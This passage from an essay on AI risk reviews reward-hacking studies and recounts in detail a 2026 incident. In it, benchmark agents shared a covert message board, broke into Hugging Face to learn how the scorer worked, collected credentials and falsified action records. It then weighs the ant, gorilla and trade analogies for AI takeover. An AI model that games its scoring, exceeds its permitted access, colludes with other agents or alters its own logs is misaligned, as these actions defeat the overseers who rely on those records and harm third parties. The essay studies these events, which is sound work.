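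The judge also flagged harder tasks more often. It flagged 8.7% of the tasks on which a model used 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those it finished in five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which was flagged least often, tended to give up after four or five turns and never opened the test files. It also completed at most 43% of its tasks. Azarm and colleagues conclude that cheating takes ability, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. Developers want to increase at least models' ability and their unwillingness to accept failure.

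### What reinforcement learning does to instrumental reasoning

If instrumental goals come from optimisation, they should become more common as developers train a model to achieve results. Alparslan and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3, whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, which invite responses such as evading shutdown, copying oneself or deceiving people. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a case of it.

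The smaller version of the model produced 19 cases out of 76 (25%) after its first stage of training, in which it imitated worked examples. The number rose when its makers trained it on comparisons between answers, reached 35 (46%) early in the reinforcement learning that followed, and fell to nine (12%) by the end. In a larger version, for which the researchers had data only from the two endpoints, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

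This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental reasoning. Training rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, and resisting shutdown doesn't help it solve them. Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts about inferring behaviour from optimisation in general look reasonable here.

The measure is rough, though. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Some of the scenarios are leading, such as one in which an AI organising a climate conference is asked to include steps that "humans may not immediately notice". Most importantly, the models only described what they would do, with no opportunity to act. The researchers also limited the length of each answer. If the later copies reasoned at greater length, some answers might have ended before reaching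 a plan, so the limit alone could have lowered the score. Alparslan and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that models trained in this way are safe.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran a benchmark called ExploitGym on agents, which were copies of a model that could run commands and work by themselves for a long time. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, retrieving the flag any other way was forbidden and counted as a failure. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

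METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that were given tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks discovered a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data and parts of its internal systems.

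Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without touching the target. But they had read the paper about the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would also check a record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI hadn't included that check, and an agent could have scored full marks just by submitting the flag.

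METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other agents' test runs and learn from them how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives this as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks, and others for login details and computing resources that the group could share. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

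Under either motive, the agent is pursuing a proxy, but METR's version is more worrying because an agent that learns how to deceive the scorer can cheat on every task, not just the one whose answer it steals. Such an agent has also stopped treating the scorer as a source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that uncertainty about the objective would make a machine defer to people. These agents were instead very uncertain about how OpenAI would score them, which gave them a reason to investigate the scorer.

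The attack did not require malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought the results would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

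In July, hundreds of agents understood that they were doing something wrong and did it anyway. Their behavior bears directly on the argument that language models are safer because they understand what people mean. Thorstad could only ask GPT-4o what it would do, whereas these agents acted. Misreading wasn't the problem in this case, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may still be right that such models rarely misread an instruction.

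### How training encouraged it

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no control for doing so. The agent gave itself extra permissions on the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

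OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident, and that unauthorised probing of the surroundings increased over at least one of them. It also found that some agents had improvised ways to communicate during training. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The developers had trained the models to work together using an official tool, and the habit of working together apparently spread to situations where the tool wasn't available.

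Both developers rewarded results, but instrumental reasoning fell during OLMo-3's training, while unauthorised access rose during OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things in different models. A likely explanation is that OpenAI's training included tasks on which gaining access helped earn reward, and OLMo-3's mostly didn't. If so, we can't predict much about whether a system will seek power from optimisation alone or from the number of possible goals. We also need to know what its training rewarded, including by accident.

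The problem was worse when agents persisted at hard tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. This matches the result in *SysAdmin*, where long, difficult tasks led to the most misbehaviour.

It also helps explain how the low rates in *SysAdmin* fit with the events of July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. But of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would discover a particular way into a system. Among 20,000 isolated agents, two would find it. If those two can tell the others, hundreds may use it. A test that runs one model at a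 time measures how often an agent discovers something, but may not show how quickly others will follow.

### Resources and self-preservation in July

The agents gathered resources to pass a test. They collected login details, took over computing capacity outside OpenAI and gained administrator rights on an internal system. This is the clearest example so far of Thorstad's second claim, that agents would pursue power and not merely find it useful. The agents did so for an objective with no obvious connection to power, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

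Self-preservation looked different, because some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing the task but might produce results that helped the rest. Others recruited volunteers and pressed agents with little budget left to take part. One agent had seen its flag too early and believed it could no longer get a legitimate score, so it had less to lose. This behavior fits the theory better than it may appear to, because these agents could leave the goal to others, like a chess robot handing over to a better player.

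The agents showed no sign of trying to take permanent control. Most of the important ones stopped suddenly early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. After Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, several noted that their access no longer worked and decided to wait, or told the board. The agents had gone to great lengths to reach the scorer, but METR's account of these last hours doesn't describe them fighting to stay connected.

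Some of the agents also tried to disguise what they had done. At least 20% of those whose records METR examined showed an interest in altering the records, and about 7% succeeded in making some entries false, in what looked like small trials. In their reasoning, they described this as a way to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to get past human reviewers. But a method that hides actions from a scorer can also hide them from a person who relies on the same records.

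It is uncertain how far these findings generalise. METR and its partner Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. These didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

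OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unusual. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the benchmark with the instructions and software its customers use, the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. But the July incident was not isolated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

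### Three readings of the same events

People who think a small error is enough for catastrophe see a system that knew what its developers wanted but did something else that had correlated with reward, much as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. They think the agents didn't do more damage because they weren't capable enough. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we will get. But the agents were trying to trick a scorer, which is a plain failure of training, and their goals weren't close to right. The incident therefore supports the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book much more than it supports the claim that value is fragile.

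People who expect errors to stay small can point out that the agents did limited harm, mostly tried to deceive a program and behaved far better under ordinary instructions. They can also say that correction worked, since Hugging Face closed the breach and OpenAI is changing its training and monitoring. However, OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board in late June and decided that they needn't stop the test. In July, the attack came about three days after the first message on the new board, and OpenAI connected its own agents with the breach only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. If people are to correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence, as Grace hopes, they will have to respond sooner than OpenAI did.

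The third group can point out that the trouble grew with effort. An agent that had given up on an impossible task after an hour would never have reached Hugging Face. Human programmers who fail a test almost never respond by breaking into another company, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do so either. The same evidence also shows a drawback of such limits, because Grok 4 Fast stayed honest partly by leaving more than half its work undone. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for solving complex tasks, and proposes to keep it while strengthening the barriers and monitoring around its models.

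## What the comparison with ants shows and where it fails

The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't seem to have wished the company any harm. Long before such incidents, people compared humans with ants to explain how an AI system could do damage without hostility. The best-known version comes from Stephen Hawking, who answered selected questions from users of Reddit's science forum in October 2015 (*Science AMA Series*, Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023).

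*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces Hawking's reply to a teacher whose AI classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher told students that AI software has no motives and merely optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent people who worry about AI. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. In his example, the manager of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but it is "too bad for the ants" if the project will flood an anthill.

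Later versions of the ant comparison often made stronger claims. In a 2016 talk that Davey (2016) describes, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris put the ants on a building site. According to TED's transcript, he warned that "the slightest divergence" between the goals of very competent machines and our own could destroy us. Émile Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replaced the dam with a suburb and concluded that a superintelligence with even slightly misaligned goals could cause human extinction.

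### What the story proves

Torres was replying to Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengeance and competitiveness that no programmer would bother to include. The dam in Hawking's story is a good answer, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that a powerful agent must be hostile to destroy a weaker one. The dam's builders have a good goal, producing green energy, and the ants die because the plan gives no weight to them.

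The story doesn't show that a slight difference in goals is enough for catastrophe, although Harris and Torres use it to make that point. People and ants don't have nearly the same goals, and nobody ever tried to make a dam builder care about what ants want. Suppose the manager could move the anthill for \$50 and the colony's survival is worth \$1,000. A manager who undervalued the colony by 10% would still move it, and only one who undervalued it by more than 95% would let it drown.

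If moving the anthill cost \$950 instead, the 10% error would doom the colony. The mistake would cost only \$50 overall, because saving the colony was barely worth the expense, but the ants would lose everything. A small error can therefore be fatal to the weaker side when the stronger side would have to give up a lot to save it. We can't learn from the story of the dam how much an AI system would have to give up to spare us.

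### What it leaves to the imagination

The story also begins with builders who are already far more powerful than the ants, so it gives no reason to think AI will become that much more powerful than people. Hawking argued for such a gap cautiously in a separate answer. If AI became better than people at designing AI, he said, it could improve itself repeatedly, and we "may" then face machines that exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

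Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells the comparison with engineers who don't care about the ants "or even notice" them. Hawking didn't say that the engineers failed to notice the ants, and an AI system would probably notice people. The agents in July paid close attention to how OpenAI would score them. People can switch off computers and build rival systems, so an AI system that regards them as an obstacle has a reason to deal with them that a dam builder doesn't have with ants. The comparison leaves out this part of the danger. It also leaves out a source of safety, since a system that notices people can negotiate with them.

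The flood also doesn't make ants extinct, because it drowns only the ants in one valley. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on his answers, used the phrase "wipe out humanity" in its headline about what AI could do, but the flood in his example destroys only an anthill. To conclude that humans could go extinct, someone has to argue that the system's project would cover the whole planet, or that the system would have a reason to hunt down the survivors.

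### Humans get to shape the system's goals

Ants had no influence over human goals. People build AI systems, choose their training and can test the results, so the comparison seems to leave out our greatest advantage. One reply is that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, as the July agents showed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer instead supposes that ants could make humans follow any instructions, and asks which ones the ants should give.

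The computer scientist Conitzer explores the possibilities in seven short imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans must do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, not just what a kind human would do for them.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about infectious disease, and many colonies die |
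| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies so that they can kill them |
| Study the world, but keep to their old jobs | They identify a deadly fungus while the colonies collapse |
| Study the world and tell ants what they learn | They can't make ants understand disease |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop a fungicide |
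| Anything that leaves ants and their surroundings unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that must stay on Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over this, then sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

Several rows correspond to real proposals. The fourth is like an AI that may only answer questions, and the last is like Russell's machine that is uncertain what people want and learns from their behaviour. Conitzer finds none of the seven completely satisfactory. Humans who may do only what ants can understand can't use most of the abilities that make them helpful, but if they may do more, the ants can't tell whether the result is good. The anteater farm is a case of reward hacking, but the ants couldn't have predicted it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

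The last memoir may not avoid the problem, because ants that understood relativity would be so unlike real ants that asking what they would want may be meaningless. The council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer thinks this would reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants believe.

Conitzer accepts that the analogy is "very much broken" as an account of how AI comes about, because ants and humans both evolved, while AI is something we make. He says this doesn't matter for his purpose, because he only wants to know what success would look like. That seems fair, but his memoirs mostly describe missed opportunities. In four of the seven, disease kills ants that it would have killed anyway, and the humans merely fail to help. Only the anteater farm leaves the ants worse off than they would be without humans. Conitzer also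 allows that people might settle for some of these outcomes. His thought experiment therefore gives us reason to doubt that a superintelligent system could give us the best possible future by following our instructions, but less reason to think that slightly wrong instructions would be fatal.

The memoirs also depend on a gap so wide that the weaker side can never understand what is happening. People have language and science, and can learn things nobody knew a century ago. Conitzer isn't confident that this will be enough, because a hundred years of quantum physics have given us little intuitive grasp of it. But he also thinks AI could be dangerous even with a much smaller gap. A system might understand the world less well than people in some ways and still outdo them in speed, scale or engineering, for instance by quickly releasing an organism that kills everyone.

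### Humans can talk and make deals

People who expect AI systems to trade with us often hear the reply that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks ants could do a lot of useful work that we can't force them to do, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. She therefore rejects the usual explanation for why we don't trade with them, which is that they have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take.

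She also estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around \$3 in sugar, so she guesses that \$5 would attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip an animal's carcass in a few weeks, which she calculates is about 70 g of meat a day, and the crumbs on the floor probably weigh less than that. The colony could therefore clean the floor for about \$5 a day, in a country where human cleaners cost around \$35 an hour.

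Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't offer them a job or tell them they'll be rewarded, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a simple message would help both sides. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that there was honey in the garden and that we would kill them if they stayed, they could leave and we wouldn't need to poison them. An AI system can talk to us, so it won't face this obstacle. Even if it had many ideas we couldn't grasp, it could still ask us to move.

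Grace's argument works well against the claim that a very powerful agent can have no use for a weak one. It gives less reason to think we would stay useful for long. She accepts that AI systems will probably do everything people can do at some point, but says this needn't happen when they become very powerful. She thinks that if our situation resembled that of ants, we might keep some niche uses for a while.

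Soares discusses the later stage in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post written partly in response to Grace. He argues that a sufficiently capable system would take people apart once it could turn the same atoms into a better trading partner. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He thinks cows have fared better partly because we can't yet make anything more useful out of the same materials, and their numbers might fall too if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

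Losing a job need not be fatal, however. Suppose people paid ants \$5 a day to clean the cafeteria until a robot could do it for \$2. The ants could go back to foraging elsewhere. They would be in danger only if people also wanted the land where they foraged and the ants had nothing left to offer for it. Trade protects the weaker side as long as the deal is worth more to the stronger side than any other use of the same land, energy and materials.

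Even a creature without useful skills can offer to move out of the way. The stronger side has reason to accept if using force would take more effort than keeping its side of the deal, but the weaker side must have somewhere to go. The stronger side must also keep its promise after the weaker side has moved, which is doubtful if nobody can punish it for breaking the deal.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Agreeing to leave us alone might therefore be risky for the first system, and he thinks killing us would be easier than watching everyone forever. A commenter on his post replied that such a system could assign several AI guards to every human using a tiny share of its resources. If the guards worked, the threat of a second superintelligence wouldn't be a reason to kill us, although people under permanent guard would have lost control of their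 future.

### Ants are still here

Humans have been building over ants' nests for thousands of years, and there are still far more ants than people. We kill them where they get in our way and otherwise leave them alone. If an AI system treated us as we treat ants, perhaps most people would hardly notice.

But ants survive for reasons that might not apply to us. They live almost everywhere, including places we have no use for, and new colonies easily replace lost ones. Species that depend on one kind of habitat do much worse. When people clear a patch of rainforest for farmland, any plant or insect species that lives only there goes extinct, and the farmers may never know it existed. Extinction as a side effect is closer to what Torres has in mind than the loss of one anthill.

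We also need many of the same conditions as ants. A human project that removed the oxygen from the air or froze the oceans would kill us as well, so we have strong reasons to avoid it, and ants benefit from our caution. An AI system wouldn't share those reasons, because computers don't breathe. In the same post, Soares argues that a system might enclose the sun to collect its energy, in which case the Earth would freeze even if the system had no interest in the people living on it. He answers the suggestion that it would mine asteroids instead by saying it could do both. If it is completely indifferent to us, it will use the living world as fuel whenever doing so yields more energy than it takes.

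Christiano, who commented at length on the post, considers pollution from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger than a machine around the sun. Either way, we can infer from the number of ants what happens to a species that shares a planet with builders who need it to stay habitable, but we can't assume that AI systems would have the same need.

### Why stronger species often leave weaker ones alone

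Some people think ants are an unusually bleak choice of comparison. Species with very unequal power often help, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, an arrangement that apparently works because the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily there. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, but hardly anyone wants to wipe them out, and most people never think about plankton.

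On this view, a more capable AI system would be better at destroying us, but also better at cooperating with us or avoiding us, so greater capability alone would be no reason to expect a worse outcome than in nature.

This overlooks what the stronger side could gain from the weaker side's resources. Suppose a system would use 100 units of resources to take some land from a rival by force and 10 to keep out of the rival's way, and the land is worth 50. Force would leave the system 50 units worse off and avoidance only 10, so it avoids the rival. If the system then becomes ten times more efficient at both, taking the land uses 10 units and brings in 50, a net gain of 40, while avoidance uses 1 and brings in nothing. The system now prefers force, even though it improved equally at both strategies.

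Greater capability could also make the land less valuable to the system, for instance by giving it access to better land elsewhere. If the land were worth only 5 units, the system would again prefer to avoid the rival. But if the loss from using force fell to 1 unit, the system would take the land even at that value.

Avoidance often lasts in nature because fighting takes energy and the weaker side can hurt the stronger one. Mutual help lasts because neither side can easily replace the other. Farmers who could pollinate crops more cheaply with machines would have less reason to look after bees. So these examples are most relevant to a future with many AI systems of limited power, where each side could still lose a lot in a conflict, and much less relevant to a single system that nobody could resist. We could still be safe from such a system if its goals did not lead it to harm us.

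### Would a little kindness be enough?

A defender could reply to the point about cars and horses that there are still plenty of horses because people like them. Soares agrees, and says an AI system that cared about humans in this way wouldn't kill us. But he thinks making a very capable system care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano objected that Soares hadn't considered how little an AI system would lose by sparing us. He guesses that killing humans would increase the system's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very weak preference about whether we live would therefore outweigh the gain from using our atoms.

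He also points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about \$100 a year. Most human societies would spend much more than that on things that don't benefit them, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and they show this much concern for others, so he sees no good reason to be confident that AI systems would show none.

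This case is the reverse of Yudkowsky's boredom example, because the system shares almost none of our values but a trace of concern for us might save our lives.

Whether it would do so depends on how much it values each additional bit of help to people. Suppose a system values paperclips in proportion to what it spends on them, and values resources spent on people in the same way but only a thousandth as much. It will spend everything on paperclips, because anything it spends on people would be worth more to it as paperclips. Now suppose it instead places a fixed value on people having enough to live on, equal to a thousandth of the value of spending all its resources on paperclips. If providing this takes one billionth of its resources, it will do so. A tiny concern therefore saves us if the first small amount of help matters most to the system. People's concern for other species seems to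 be partly like this, since many people would be sad to see the last tiger die but don't want to fill the world with tigers.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something rather like humans. He thinks it might then replace us with something it liked better. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also want to change it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals, and the animals that remained could be very different from the original ones. Christiano replied that when people try to help other creatures and find that the creatures hate the help, they normally try something else. Soares still doubted that an AI system would respect our wishes in the right way, although he became somewhat more open to the idea that it would keep people alive but change them.

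Christiano's reply is convincing about the kind of concern most people have for others. The dispute is over whether AI systems would have that kind of concern, and human behaviour is only one example to judge from. Training on human writing might give them that concern, or it might produce systems that can describe kindness without being motivated by it.

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between powerful AI systems, in which a delay of a few days could decide who wins, even though it would barely matter to the winner afterwards. A fairly weak system might also kill many people because it had to threaten them to gain control, or because it couldn't be sure of keeping them in check otherwise. A little kindness would protect us less in these cases, because a system that spared us could lose.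 Soares expects such conflicts to be short, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Even if nobody died, humans who could live on a small reserve only as long as an AI system allowed it would have permanently lost control of the future. That is still a catastrophe in the sense used in the main argument. A small amount of kindness in the AI system could save human lives, but it would not make a takeover acceptable. Christiano says a takeover should be strongly avoided whether or not people would die.

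### Gorillas as a better comparison

Russell prefers to compare us with gorillas. Their ancestors gave rise to the line that led to humans, and now the gorillas' future depends on what we decide. Elon Musk makes a similar comparison, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He says that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, so few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left.

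Gorillas are more like us than ants are. They are intelligent and form close relationships. The gap between their minds and ours is far smaller than the gap between an ant's and ours, but it was still large enough for us to take control of nearly everything that affects them. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, who overtook gorillas, much as people would give rise to AI, although those ancestors had no idea this was happening.

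People notice gorillas, and many of us are fond of them. Conservationists work hard to protect them, while farmers and loggers who have nothing against gorillas clear the forests where they live. This fits Christiano's idea of slight kindness quite well, but also shows its limits. Our concern has helped keep gorillas alive, but it hasn't stopped us from taking most of what they had, and they have no say in how much we leave them. The gorilla comparison illustrates the danger of permanently losing control, while Hawking's comparison, in which the ants drown, illustrates the danger of being killed.

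Some of the earlier objections also apply to the comparison with gorillas. Gorillas can't negotiate with us or examine our goals. They didn't choose to produce humans, and they couldn't delay our arrival until they understood us better. A closer comparison would be with gorillas that could design the first humans, study them in a laboratory and decide when to let them out. Those gorillas would be in a much better position than real ones, provided they could recognise a human who was only pretending to be friendly.

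### Why none of these animals gives us a probability

Musk also tells a version of the ant story in which people build a road, and he has said that he meant it as a risk and not as a prediction. That is a sensible way to use it, because a prediction would depend almost entirely on which animals we count. Disaster looks rare if we count every species equally, since people have never disturbed many kinds of sea creature, but common if we count only large animals that need the same land as we do. If we generalized from horses, we would expect to be safe until something replaces us, and if we generalized from bees, we would expect to be looked after.

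The animals aren't independent pieces of evidence, because in nearly every case the powerful species is humans. The examples of ants, cows and gorillas show how one kind of mind, with human needs and sympathies, has treated many other species. From a thousand more animals we would learn more about humans, but very little about a mind produced by training.

The people who disagreed under Soares's post knew the same facts about horses and cows, but they differed about what AI systems would value and how a struggle for control would go. Facts about ants could not have settled either point. Soares thought that a system with no concern for us would kill everyone, and he didn't expect developers to succeed in giving it any. Christiano thought there was about an even chance of billions of deaths after a takeover. Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than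 99% of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.
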